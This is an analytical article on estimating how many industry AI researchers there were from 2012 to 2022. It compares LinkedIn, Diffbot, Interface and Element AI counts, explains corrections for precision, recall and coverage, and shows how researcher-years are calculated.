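# Estimating industry AI researcher headcounts from 2012 to 2022

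## What a count of industry AI researchers has to measure

An industry AI researcher works for a company and mainly looks for new methods or results in artificial intelligence, whether or not the results are published. Technology companies hired a growing number of these researchers between 2012 and 2022, many of them from universities. The total is uncertain, partly because nobody kept a register and partly because the people making estimates often counted different groups.

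### Why the number matters

Economists and forecasters often treat AI progress as the output of a production process with two main inputs, computing power and research labour. They usually measure research labour in researcher-years, each equal to one researcher working for one year.

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and no more expensively. One version of his calculation treats every 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, so faster growth in the number of researchers means more trials per year. No source he reviewed reported the growth in AI researchers directly, so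 he used indirect measures such as conference attendance and paper counts. He found a range of 3% to 21% a year and settled on 11%. Growth of 3% gives about 3 trials a year, and growth of 21% gives about 19. On his central assumptions about how hard AGI is, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.2% at the lower growth rate and 11% at the higher one, so uncertainty about researcher growth changes the forecast by a factor of more than three.

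Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, put even more weight on people. They model research output as Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8, where K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is a productivity term. Doubling the number of researchers raises output by about 74%, compared with about 15% for doubling computing power. For L, they had to use everyone in the United States who worked as a computer systems analyst or computer scientist. They accept that this overstates the number of AI researchers, but argue that the error is harmless as long as AI researchers remain a fixed proportion of the larger group. It is doubtful that the proportion stayed fixed in the decade after 2012. Douglas and Verstyuk think AI's share of computing power grew substantially in those years, and if its share of computer scientists grew too, their series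 understates the growth in the number of AI researchers.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) came closer to counting the right people. They studied how easily research labour can replace computing power at four AI labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Their headcounts came from PitchBook, a commercial database that does not separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff. Again, the method works if research and engineering staff remain a constant share of the total. Better headcounts alone would not have settled their question, because two versions of the model gave opposite answers on the same 27 observations, and they considered their figures for research computing even coarser than the headcounts.

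A constant error matters more when a model uses the absolute number of researchers. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, starts from about 20,000 people who wrote machine-learning papers in 2019, adopts a "ballpark" figure of 50,000 researchers, and multiplies by a salary of $100,000 to get $5 billion a year. Its default input, however, is $10 billion, with a range extending a factor of five in either direction.

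Researcher-years are an imperfect measure of progress. People working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, so ten times as many researchers will probably not produce ten times the results. Researchers also differ in talent, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the possibility that no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. In the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers imagined the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. They judged that halving the fall in computing costs would have been the most damaging change and that halving researcher effort would have been among the least. But they thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, so a count of researchers is still useful.

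### What official statistics offered

US statistical agencies did not count AI researchers in companies during these years, and the nearest official categories were far too broad or too narrow. In *The U.S. AI Workforce*, Gehlhaus and Mutis (2021) used the government's occupation codes to identify 54 occupations whose members did AI work or could do it with minor training. Those occupations held 14 million people in 2018, about 9% of US employment, and included project managers, compliance officers and graphic designers. Gehlhaus and Mutis counted whole occupations because they wanted to measure the pool of potential talent, and they said that nobody could estimate the exact share actively working in AI.

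Classifying employers instead of occupations produced the opposite result. *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence* (Lane, Owen Smith and Weinberg) reports that Texas applied a new federal industry code for AI in February 2024 and found 298 firms with a total of 1,021 workers. An industry code covers firms whose business is AI but misses AI staff at banks, hospital groups and carmakers. Lane and colleagues add that most countries' national statistics systems cannot reliably track even spending in frontier fields of research.

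The Census Bureau added questions on AI to its Annual Business Survey, starting with the 2019 edition, though Potok (2024) still described official measures of AI's economic effects as "nascent". According to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls on the statistical agencies to study AI's effects on the labour market, not how many people build it.

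### Why 2012 to 2022

In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin. Large companies then began to compete for people who knew deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. Starting the count in 2012 is a convention, since researchers' move into companies had no single starting point. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) cites a rise in the share of deep-learning papers with a company-affiliated author from about 0 to 40% between 2006 and 2014.

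The period ends with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which brought a rush of money and new staff into the field. Up to then, a count of people is also a reasonable measure of research labour, because AI systems do not yet complicate it. Whitfill and Wu treat all research labour before 2025 as human, an assumption they call very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

### Who belongs in the count

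The widest group is AI practitioners, meaning everyone who builds or applies AI systems at work. Technical AI staff are the practitioners who write the code, prepare the data and train the models. AI researchers are the technical staff whose main work is finding new methods or results, and industry researchers are the AI researchers who work for companies rather than universities or government bodies. The narrowest group is industry researchers who do frontier work, which is research aimed at advancing the most capable AI systems of its time.

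These categories do not nest neatly because of research engineers. They build the code, infrastructure and experiments that research depends on, and at a leading lab they may spend every day on frontier work without being researchers in the sense above. A figure for "people on frontier work" can therefore be larger than the figure for researchers doing it.

Under the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international rulebook for research statistics, a research engineer could count as either a researcher or a technician. The manual defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge" and includes software development among their activities. Technicians carry out technical tasks, including preparing computer programs, normally under a researcher's supervision. The manual recommends classifying people by what they actually did on the project, rather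 than by job title, degree or seniority alone. An outside observer can usually see a person's title and degree but very little of their work.

Five invented employees show how much turns on such choices. The last two columns count industry researchers only, in a single calendar year.

| Employee | Place in the groups | Headcount on 31 December | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist at a bank who builds fraud detectors with standard methods | Technical AI staff | 0 | 0 |
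| Research engineer at a leading lab, all year | Technical AI staff, on frontier work | 0 | 0 |
| PhD student on a research internship, June to August | Industry researcher for three months | 0 | 0.25 |
| Professor who does research for a company one day a week | Industry researcher, part-time | 1 | 0.2 |
| Scientist at a closed lab who never publishes, all year | Industry researcher, on frontier work | 1 | 1 |
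| Total | | 2 | 1.45 |

Counting research engineers as researchers adds one to both totals. The intern counts because the OECD treats doctoral students engaged in research as researchers. The professor's university will also report the professor, so adding company and university headcounts together counts the same person twice. The unpublished scientist counts because the definition doesn't depend on publication, but a count based on papers is likely to miss them.

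### Headcount, flow and researcher-years

The OECD's manual lists three kinds of headcount: the number of people in a group on a given date, the average number over the year, and the total number who took part at any time in the year. For the five employees, these are 2, 2.25 and 3. The OECD prefers the count on a given date because people who change jobs are easily counted twice in the total over a year.

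Full-time equivalents correct for part-time effort. The OECD divides the hours a person actually spent on research by the hours conventionally worked in the same period, so a full-time employee who spends 30% of the year on research counts as 0.3, and no one can count as more than 1. It also advises leaving out people below about 0.1, or roughly 20 working days a year. If the professor in the table had worked for the company only one day a month, the professor would drop out of the headcount as well.

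A flow is the number of researchers who join or leave over a period. A lab with 100 researchers that hires 30 and loses 10 ends the year with 120, but its size can't be worked out from the 30 and the 10 alone. Much of the evidence on the AI labour market concerns flows or demand. Zwetsloot and colleagues, for instance, report that AI job postings on the website Indeed more than doubled between 2015 and 2018. This suggests that companies were hiring rapidly, or trying to, but converting it into a headcount would require knowing how many posts they filled and how many people left.

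Researcher-years come from adding up headcounts over time, after any correction for part-time work. If the headcount grows at a steady exponential rate, the sum has a simple form:

researcher-years = (final headcount − initial headcount) ÷ g

Here g is the continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the final headcount to the initial one, divided by the number of years. If, for illustration, the number of industry researchers grew from 1,000 to 10,000 over the ten years from 2012 to 2022, then g is ln 10 ÷ 10, or about 0.23 (growth of 26% a year), and the total is 9,000 ÷ 0.23, or about 39,000 researcher-years.

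Adding up the eleven annual snapshots from 2012 to 2022 would give nearly 45,000 researcher-years, but this counts eleven years of work when only ten have passed. The shape of the growth affects the total more, since a straight-line rise between the same starting and ending headcounts gives 55,000.

Under exponential growth, about 55% of the effort falls in the last three years, so errors in the late headcounts affect the total most. Halving the 2022 figure to 5,000 cuts the total by 36%, to about 25,000, while halving the 2012 figure to 500 cuts it by 19%. If a definition counts twice as many people as it should in every year, the total doubles but the growth rate stays the same. That error would not affect Davidson's calculation, which uses percentage growth, but it would inflate the result of a model that multiplies researchers by salaries.

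### Where the estimates come from

Official statistics did not supply headcounts of industry AI researchers, so people turned to three other kinds of source. Some searched LinkedIn for profiles that mention AI skills or job titles. This can find staff who never publish, but it depends on who has a profile and what they put in it. Others counted people who published papers at research conferences, which is direct evidence of research but misses company staff with little reason to publish. The third source was companies' own disclosures, in accounts or public statements, which may give a sound total for staff but don't show how many are researchers.

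Published totals differ by more than seventyfold. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) reports an estimate of fewer than 10,000 people worldwide with the expertise to create machine-learning systems, while Zwetsloot and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 700,000 people skilled in machine learning. Both figures include universities as well as companies. Even the generous margin in *GATE*, a factor of five in either direction, spans only a factor of 25.

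## Counting people from LinkedIn profiles

LinkedIn is a professional networking site whose members write their own profiles, listing their jobs, employers, education and skills. Because profiles name employers, an analyst can separate company staff from academics. *How LinkedIn's Economic Graph helps to create jobs and growth* (Weiner, Ó Muineacháin and Pospisil, 2017) put the site's membership at more than 530 million.

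A typical count has five steps:

1. Members describe their jobs and skills in their own words, or pick skills from LinkedIn's standard list.
2. An analyst searches the profiles for keywords such as "machine learning".
3. The analyst filters out people who mention AI but don't build it, such as recruiters.
4. The analyst adds up the profiles that remain.
5. The analyst divides the total among countries, using the location on each profile.

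Counts of AI researchers on LinkedIn can differ by a large factor depending on which profiles they include. For its 2018 estimate, the Canadian company Element AI searched for people with recent PhDs, according to IndustryWeek. Other counts include anyone who lists a relevant skill.

### A classifier trained on job adverts

*Identifying AI talents among LinkedIn members* (Roca, 2019) describes the search and the filter in unusual detail. Roca worked for Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, and had access to the underlying database. He wanted to find the people who actually implement AI. He noted that "Artificial Intelligence is not a job title, it is a field," and LinkedIn had no category for these people.

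Roca began with a deliberately broad search. The keywords were the names of seven software libraries, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and scikit-learn, and six general terms: artificial intelligence, computational intelligence, reinforcement learning, machine learning, deep learning and neural networks. He added translations for countries where members write in other languages. A single match in someone's job title, job description or skills put them in the pool. He looked only at each person's current or most recent job, so the method doesn't show who worked in AI in earlier years.

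The pool included salespeople, recruiters and public speakers who worked around AI without building it. To remove them, Roca wanted to train a text classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort documents into groups. He started labelling profiles by hand, but this took too long and risked building his own biases into the program. He used LinkedIn job adverts instead, assuming that recruiters describe jobs more consistently than members describe themselves. Adverts containing AI keywords served as examples of AI practitioners, unless the title also contained a term such as "sales", "recruiter", "product manager" or "evangelist", in which case they served as examples of non-practitioners. The non-practitioner examples made up 30% of the training data.

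The best classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups as cleanly as it can, here by the words in each advert. Roca tested it on 2,858 adverts held back from training, and it misclassified 8, an accuracy of 99.7%. He then ran it on the profiles, converted its output into a score between 0 and 1, and kept only people who scored at least 0.95. He called this threshold arbitrary, but he wanted a high one to keep non-practitioners out of the sample, even if it also excluded some genuine practitioners near the cut-off.

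The 99.7% mainly measures how well the classifier learned the keyword rules that produced its training labels, not how well the method works on real people. The same rules produced the test labels, and nobody had read the test adverts to decide which ones described AI work. If an advert for a product manager involved training models, the rules would have labelled it as non-AI, and the classifier would have been counted as correct for agreeing.

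Profiles are also messier than adverts. Roca noted that some members list fashionable skills without any experience or training in them. Others write almost nothing, and a practitioner's profile never reaches the classifier if it contains none of the keywords.

The share of accepted profiles that belong to practitioners also depends on how many non-practitioners are in the pool. Suppose a classifier accepts 99% of practitioners and 5% of everyone else. If 30% of the pool are non-practitioners, as in Roca's adverts, about 98% of the people it accepts are practitioners. If 80% are non-practitioners, the same classifier's figure falls to about 83%. Roca didn't know the proportion among real profiles. He acknowledged that he lacked the labelled profiles needed to measure accuracy, and that if he'd had them he would have trained the classifier on them in the first place.

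Roca did not give a world total. LinkedIn's research team had a policy against publishing raw counts, and he thought any count from his method should be a range, with a score attached, because the count depended on the threshold. He did not claim that LinkedIn members were statistically representative, and his 44 countries did not include mainland China, India, Japan, South Korea or Israel. He used the results for rankings and percentages, which he expected to stay much the same across a wide range of thresholds. This approach is reasonable for comparing industries within a country, but less so for comparing countries, because LinkedIn is more popular in some than in others.

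### Correcting a raw count

Three quantities connect the number of profiles that a search flags to the number of people in the real group. Precision is the share of flagged people who really belong to the group. Recall is the share of the group's members on the site whom the search finds. Coverage is the share of the whole group that has a profile on the site at all. The correction is:

true number = flagged profiles × precision ÷ (recall × coverage)

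Multiplying by precision removes the people the search flagged by mistake. Dividing by recall adds the people on LinkedIn whom the search missed, and dividing by coverage adds those who aren't on LinkedIn.

Few studies have measured precision and recall in identifying AI workers. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) reports both for job adverts. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to recognise adverts for people who develop AI systems. Unlike Roca, they labelled their test adverts by hand. Of the 108 adverts, 45 were for AI development. The classifier found 43 of these, a recall of 95.6%, and wrongly flagged 7 others, for a precision of 86.0%.

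Even these figures may not hold outside the test, where AI development adverts are much rarer. Such adverts made up 42% of the test set, but the classifier flagged only about 1.6 million (0.3%) of the 485 million US adverts posted between January 2010 and February 2026. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the adverts that weren't for AI development, those errors would make up about 30% of the 1.6 million.

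The table applies the formula to two imaginary searches that each flag 100,000 people. The loose search accepts any profile with an AI keyword, in a country where nearly everyone in the field uses LinkedIn. The strict search keeps only high-scoring profiles, in a country where few people use it.

| | Loose search, high coverage | Strict search, low coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged profiles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
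| Precision | 50% | 86% |
| Recall | 95% | 60% |
| Coverage | 90% | 40% |
| Estimated true number | about 58,000 | about 358,000 |

The same raw count can therefore correspond to true numbers that differ by a factor of six. It can also be right by accident. If precision and recall match what Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita measured and coverage is 90%, the errors cancel and the corrected figure is almost exactly 100,000.

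The precision of a LinkedIn search depends on whom the analyst wants to count. If 86% of the profiles it returns belong to people who develop AI, less than 10% could belong to industry researchers, who are a small part of that group.

### LinkedIn's count in 2017

Two years before Roca's paper, LinkedIn did publish a worldwide count of AI talent, which came to more than 1.9 million people. Zhou (2017), in *AI talent numbers in China set to rise*, dates the report to 6 July 2017, and Yicai Global's *Firms Are Ready to Pay Lucrative Salaries for AI Talent* gives its title as the "Global AI Talent Report". LinkedIn issued it only in Chinese, and TechNode's *Is China really that far ahead in AI research* (2017) is the fullest account in English. LinkedIn defined the field broadly, including speech recognition, autonomous driving and natural language processing as well as deep learning. It counted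 only people in technical roles, such as engineers, and not those in other jobs at technology companies, such as marketing.

The United States had more than 850,000 of these people, or about 45%. India followed with over 150,000, the United Kingdom with over 140,000 and Canada with over 80,000. China had just over 50,000, roughly level with France and Australia.

The 1.9 million people were all members registered on LinkedIn at the end of March 2017 (Wu, 2017, *Top 10 countries with most AI professionals*). In the formula, 1.9 million is the number of flagged profiles before any correction. Within a year, Synced's *China Prepares for AI Talent Shortage* (2018) omitted this detail, describing "1.9 million AI engineers worldwide" and rounding the American figure up to about one million.

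The work experience of the people counted suggests that many were not AI specialists in the modern sense. TechNode reports that 65.4% of them, over 1.2 million people, had worked for more than ten years. Their careers therefore began by early 2007, at least five years before the deep learning boom. Some would have worked in older branches of AI, but most had probably come from general software or hardware work. LinkedIn's list of the ten largest employers of AI staff in China included Intel, AMD and HP, which supports this interpretation.

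The 1.9 million figure is best read as a generous count of AI practitioners. LinkedIn had 19,000 industry AI researchers among its members if they made up 1% of that count, and 95,000 if they made up 5%. The published breakdown gives no basis for choosing between these percentages.

### How LinkedIn defines AI skills and AI jobs

LinkedIn's standard list of skills has grown from about 35,000 entries in 2019 to more than 41,000. Its staff sort these into 249 groups, helped by software that places skills close together if they tend to appear on the same profiles. In 2020, the top skills in the AI group included data structures and Pandas, according to the OECD's methodological note *OECD.AI data from partners* (2020). Data structures are ways of organising information in a program, and Pandas is a tool for handling tables of data. Many programmers could list either one without having done any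 AI work.

In 2023 LinkedIn divided AI skills into two categories. According to a later note, *LinkedIn data*, "AI engineering" covers technical skills such as machine learning, computer vision and TensorFlow, and data structures and Pandas no longer appear among its top skills. "AI literacy" covers the use of finished products, with skills such as prompt engineering, ChatGPT and Midjourney. Without this division, the AI workforce would have appeared to grow sharply after ChatGPT's release, because office workers added chatbots to their profiles as skills. A series that spans 2023 has to use only the engineering category, and its earlier years may still include people who qualified under the older, looser skill group.

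LinkedIn also has a definition of "AI talent" based on job titles. It sorts titles into about 15,000 occupations and combines these into about 3,600 broader jobs. A job counts as an AI job if it requires AI skills, which LinkedIn judges from how common those skills are among people who hold that job. Everyone in an AI job counts as AI talent. The OECD's *2023 LinkedIn data on OECD.AI* describes the definitions behind the 2023 data as more specific than before.

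LinkedIn's definition of AI jobs is still broad because it includes data scientists. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita found that only 52% of US adverts for data scientists were for AI development, compared with 94% for machine-learning engineers. If the jobs people hold resemble those adverts, nearly half of the data scientists in LinkedIn's total don't build AI. The definition also doesn't separate researchers from engineers, although LinkedIn does sort jobs into broad functions, including one called "Research".

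### Why the AI Index figures are not headcounts

The best-known LinkedIn figures on AI appear in the AI Index, Stanford University's annual collection of AI statistics. They measure how quickly AI hiring is growing and how common AI skills are, but they cannot be used to calculate a headcount.

For the hiring figures in the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, LinkedIn counted the members in each country who listed AI skills and joined a new employer in a given year. It divided that count by all its members in the country, then divided the resulting hiring rate by the average rate for 2015 and 2016. If a country has a million members and its AI hires rise from an average of 500 in those two years to 1,500, its hiring rate goes from 0.05% to 0.15% and its index is 3. A country with a hundred times as many members and AI hires would also have an index of 3.

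Later editions of the AI Index compare the growth of AI hiring with the growth of all hiring. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) ranked New Zealand first and the United States ninth on this measure for 2021. A country with a small AI workforce can rank high because a small workforce can grow faster than a large one.

LinkedIn's skill penetration figures are even further from a headcount. For each occupation, LinkedIn identifies the 50 most characteristic skills, giving less weight to skills that appear across many occupations, such as Microsoft Word. If 4 of the 50 skills for engineers are AI skills, the penetration among engineers is 8%. LinkedIn averages these percentages across occupations and compares countries on the occupations they share. India scored 3.09 times the global average for 2015 to 2021, and the United States scored 2.24 times. AI skills were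 more typical of Indian members' occupations, but India did not necessarily have more AI workers.

LinkedIn's membership grows every year and differs greatly between countries, so a raw count would rise whenever more people joined the site. Dividing the count by membership removes much of this effect, but readers then can't recover a headcount from the published figure.

Occasionally a source gives enough information to work back to a headcount. *How AI is Changing the Workforce* (2025), by LinkedIn's chief economist, Karin Kimbrough, put AI talent at around 1% of LinkedIn's one billion members, which implies about 10 million people, five times the count from 2017. But membership had roughly doubled in the meantime and LinkedIn had changed its definitions, so the AI workforce did not necessarily grow fivefold.

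### Countries where few people use LinkedIn

The AI Index normally includes a country only if LinkedIn covers at least about 40% of its workforce and records at least ten AI hires a month. In 2019, 25 countries and regions met both conditions, and Germany, Japan and South Korea were not among them. The editors added China and India because of their economic importance, but warned that LinkedIn covered less than 40% of the workforce in each. India remains an exception in *LinkedIn data*. China no longer appears in the LinkedIn charts in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

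The 40% rule is a sensible minimum for publishing trends, but it does not make headcounts comparable between countries. If two countries have equal numbers of AI staff, but LinkedIn covers 80% of them in one and 20% in the other, the first will appear to have four times as many. The rule is also based on coverage of the whole workforce, and coverage of AI staff could be quite different. Roca thought LinkedIn was strong among computing professionals, which would make coverage of AI staff better than the national figure suggests.

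LinkedIn's coverage in China was probably poor, even among engineers. TechNode described the site as struggling there with cultural and political problems in 2017, so the figure of 50,000 is likely to be far too low, which would make the world total too low as well.

### Rebuilding 2012 from later profiles

Because LinkedIn profiles include dates of employment, an analyst can use today's profiles to count who was working in AI in 2012. This may be an easy way to produce a series for the whole decade, but it relies on profiles as they stand today rather than records made in 2012.

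Many LinkedIn profiles were created years after the earliest jobs they list. Membership had passed 1.3 billion by January 2026, according to LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026), so at least 59% of current members joined after December 2017. Those who were already working in 2012 filled in that part of their career from memory. People who retired or left the field may never have created a profile, which would make the 2012 workforce look too small.

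Members can also edit their job histories. Someone who worked as a statistician in 2012 may now call the same job "data scientist" or mention machine learning in its description, because employers search for those terms.

Skills cause the same problem on a larger scale, because a profile lists them for the person and not for a particular job. An engineer who learned deep learning in 2018 could appear to have had the skill in 2012. The World Economic Forum's *How artificial intelligence is shaking up the job market* reports that AI skills on LinkedIn increased by 190% between 2015 and 2017, which means many people added them well after 2012.

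LinkedIn can partly correct for this because it records when members add a skill. For the skill figures in the 2019 AI Index, it counted a skill only if the member had added it while holding the job in question, which excludes skills added in later jobs. This rule doesn't help with an engineer who stayed in one job from 2010 to 2019 and added "deep learning" in 2018.

The errors affect the growth rate as well as the level. In the earlier illustrative example, the number of industry researchers rises from 1,000 in 2012 to 10,000 in 2022, or 26% a year. If later profile edits inflate the 2012 figure to 2,000, estimated growth falls to 17% a year. If 30% of the 2012 researchers are missing instead, it rises to 30% a year. Both errors are probably present, and it is hard to tell which is larger without profiles saved at the time.

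Self-reported skills can be a misleading measure of growth even over a single year. The property firm CBRE counted 751,000 AI-skilled workers in the United States and Canada in June 2026, up 45% in twelve months, and The State of AI (2026) traces the number to LinkedIn data. Some of an increase that large must come from people who updated their profiles but were doing the same work as before.

### Two wider searches, by Diffbot and Interface

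Diffbot, a Silicon Valley company whose software extracts facts from web pages, tried to avoid relying on a single site. Diffbot (2018) searched its database for people skilled in machine learning. Xconomy's *Diffbot's A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise* reports that it found 720,325 people worldwide, including 221,592 in the United States. This is probably the estimate of more than 700,000 that Zwetsloot and colleagues cite.

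Diffbot's software read CVs, personal websites, company biographies, university directories, news articles, research papers and professional sites such as GitHub. It looked for terms including "machine learning", "neural networks" and "TensorFlow", and used context to exclude people such as the drummer in a band called Machine Learning. Diffbot's chief executive, Mike Tung, argued that leading academics and company experts are easier to find this way than on LinkedIn, where new graduates and jobseekers commonly create profiles. He was promoting his own product, but the argument is plausible, and it suggests that LinkedIn may miss some of the people most important to include in a count of researchers.

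Diffbot searched more widely than LinkedIn, but for a narrower skill, and found fewer people. Its American total is about a quarter of LinkedIn's from the year before, and its American share of the world total is 31%, compared with LinkedIn's 45%. Diffbot searched in several languages, so better coverage of other countries may explain some of the difference in shares. Its count still isn't limited to researchers, because it includes people without PhDs and practitioners who can write machine-learning code. It also mixes university staff with company staff.

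The data company Zeki identifies people from their research papers, datasets and AI models. The 2026 *AI Index Report* uses Zeki's count of 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. This is within 1% of Diffbot's American figure, but the two counts describe quite different groups, because Diffbot counted people seven years earlier and required evidence of skill rather than output.

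Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) uses a much larger collection of profiles. Interface, a European think tank, got its data from Revelio Labs, a company that gathers public professional profiles and job adverts. From 616 million people in September 2025, Interface identified about 1.6 million as the global AI workforce. It describes them as technical AI professionals, but the lowest of its three tiers, Tier 0, consists of people in non-technical jobs in the AI industry or with an interest in AI. Tier 1 contains software and data professionals who may use simple machine learning. Only the AI researchers and engineers in Tier 2 work directly with deep learning.

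| Count | Total | Who is in it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, March 2017 | over 1.9 million | Members in technical roles across a broad range of AI fields | People without LinkedIn profiles, especially in China |
| Diffbot, 2018 | 720,325 | People with machine-learning skills, in companies and universities | People whose skills don't appear on public web pages |
| Interface, September 2025 | about 1.6 million | Non-technical AI staff, software and data professionals, AI researchers and engineers | China |

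The headcount for Germany depends heavily on which tiers are included. Interface counts nearly 25,000 people there in Tier 0, more than 75,000 in Tier 1 and more than 17,000 in Tier 2. Only those in Tier 2, about one in seven of the total, are AI researchers or engineers, and the number of researchers alone must be smaller.

Interface used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to assign people to tiers, and checked it against 100 profiles classified by hand. Its tiers matched the manual ones for 80 profiles. This accuracy is lower than Roca's 99.7% but more informative, because the test used real profiles. With a sample of 100, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%.

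Interface argues that national totals are more reliable than the classification of any one person. That is true if the mistakes in each direction roughly cancel, but they may not, because the tiers are very unequal in size. If the model wrongly placed one in ten of Germany's software and data professionals in Tier 2, those people would make up about 7,500 of the country's 17,000 researchers and engineers.

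## The Element AI and Tencent estimates, 2017 to 2020

The Montreal software company Element AI published an estimate of the world's AI talent every year from 2017 to 2020. Its totals rose from fewer than 10,000 people to almost half a million, mostly because it counted different groups of people each time. The Chinese internet company Tencent published a single estimate of about 300,000 in December 2017. Element AI's last report comes close to giving a figure for industry researchers, although neither company set out to count them.

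| Year | Element AI's total | People in the total | Separate count of people who publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | fewer than 10,000 | People active at academic AI conferences over seven years | None |
| 2018 | 22,064 | PhD holders on LinkedIn with AI and coding skills | About 5,400 conference experts |
| 2019 | 36,524 | Self-described AI specialists on LinkedIn | 22,400 authors at 21 conferences |
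| 2020 | 477,956 | People in technical AI roles, from research to data architecture | Authors on arXiv, a website for papers that have not yet been through peer review |

### What Element AI counted in 2017 and 2018

Element AI gave its first figure without explaining its method, and journalists described the figure in different ways. TOPBOTS's *How To Beat Google and Facebook In The War For AI Talent* says it counted people qualified to do state-of-the-art AI research and engineering. Slashdot quotes an article from The Verge in which an independent AI lab, probably Element AI, says that only 10,000 people could lead serious new AI projects. The following February, Element AI explained that it had searched only for people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years, according to IndustryWeek. That search would miss engineers who built AI products but never went to conferences,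 and it could include people who had presented one paper years earlier and then left the field.

For its 2018 estimate, Element AI searched LinkedIn for people with PhDs whose profiles mentioned AI, a technical field such as deep learning, computer vision or robotics, and coding tools such as Python, TensorFlow or Theano. It found 22,064 people, of whom 3,074 were looking for work, according to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration of AI researchers*.

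Accounts of the search disagree about when people had to have earned their PhDs. IndustryWeek reports 2015 or later, while BetaKit reports 2015 or earlier, so that they would have some work experience. Element AI also said that without the date limit there were at most 90,000 people with the right skills, which makes IndustryWeek's version much more likely. In that version, about a quarter of the 90,000 finished their PhDs in the three years from 2015 to 2017, which is plausible in a growing field, whereas in BetaKit's version three-quarters would have finished in the two years after 2015.

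If IndustryWeek is right, the total of 22,064 left out most of the people with the skills Element AI wanted, including nearly all the senior ones. It also provides no information about the start of the decade, because everyone it included was still a student in 2012 or had yet to begin a PhD.

Element AI also ran a stricter search to avoid counting people who used "AI" as a buzzword. It required specific software such as Torch, Caffe or NLTK, and found 6,138 people. This roughly matches Element AI's view, which Zwetsloot and colleagues quote, that only about a quarter of the 22,000 knew the technology well enough to help take it from research to application.

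But the stricter search probably favoured jobseekers. Of the 6,138 people it found, 1,735 (28%) said they were available for work. If all 6,138 were also in the larger group, only about 8% of the other 15,926 people in that group were available. People looking for a job have a reason to list every piece of software they can use, while a well-known scientist at a company lab may list none. A stricter search can therefore remove some of the strongest researchers along with the people who exaggerate.

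The country totals show how much the result depended on LinkedIn. FactorDaily lists 9,010 people in the United States (41% of the total), 1,861 in the United Kingdom and 1,154 in Canada, but only 413 in China and 386 in India. Canada appeared to have nearly three times as many AI researchers as China, but in Element AI's conference data a year later, 11% of authors worked in China and 4% in Canada.

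### Why the totals are not a time series

Element AI (2019) announced that the number of qualified AI specialists had risen 66% in about a year, from 22,064 to 36,524. Its chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, attributed the "dramatic increase" to major investments in AI by companies and governments. Over a similar period, the number of authors at leading AI conferences rose by 19%.

A fixed cut-off date could explain much of the difference. If Element AI still required a PhD earned since 2015, the 2018 search covered three years of graduates and the 2019 search covered four, so the total would have risen by a third even if the same number of people had graduated each year. If the number of graduates had grown by 19% a year, the total would have risen by 47%. Element AI probably kept some limit on graduation date, since removing it would have pushed the total towards 90,000.

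The description of the group also changed, from "PhD-educated researchers" in 2018 to data scientists and "industry-related talent" in 2019 who identified themselves as AI specialists. However, Python Programming Learning Circle's *Where Are the World's AI Experts?* reports that the LinkedIn search still required a PhD. Edits to existing profiles could also have raised the total.

The count of publishing experts changed even more, rising just over fourfold from about 5,400 in the 2018 report to 22,400 in the 2019 report, mainly because Element AI went from 3 conferences to 21. The growth rate of 19% must compare the same conferences in both years, which implies about 18,800 authors in 2017. Adding conferences therefore multiplied the count by about 3.5, and growth in the field multiplied it by about 1.2. The wider set of conferences also changed who was in the sample. Python Programming Learning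 Circle gives the share of women among authors as 12% in the three-conference data and 18% in the larger set, and a shift that large in one year is unlikely to reflect a real change in the field.

The author counts still give the best growth rate in these reports. VentureBeat (2019) reports a 36% rise from 2015 to 2018, or about 11% a year, which is also the rate Davidson chose for his forecast. Growth was about 7% a year from 2015 to 2017, then 19% from 2017 to 2018. These rates may be somewhat low, because conferences have limited room. Element AI (2020) gave this as its reason for switching to arXiv, which has no such limit and includes more applied work. Because of the switch, the 2020 author figures do not continue the earlier series.

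The largest jump came in 2020, when the total rose thirteenfold, from 36,524 to 477,956. Element AI had widened its definition to include jobs in machine-learning engineering, technical implementation and data architecture. If the 2019 group had grown by another 19%, it would have reached about 43,500, and the wider definition would account for the other 434,000 people, or 91% of the new total. The 2019 group may have grown faster, but even if it had doubled, the wider definition would account for 85%.

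Taken together, the totals from February 2018 and October 2020 would imply that the world's AI talent grew almost 22-fold in under three years. Growth of 19% a year would have increased it by about 60% over the same period.

### How many researchers were in the 2020 total?

*Global AI talent report 2020* (Desrosiers, 2020) is the only edition that divides people by role. It puts 61% of the 477,956 people in productization, 38% in engineering and 1% in research. Productization means turning a working prototype into a product that runs reliably at scale.

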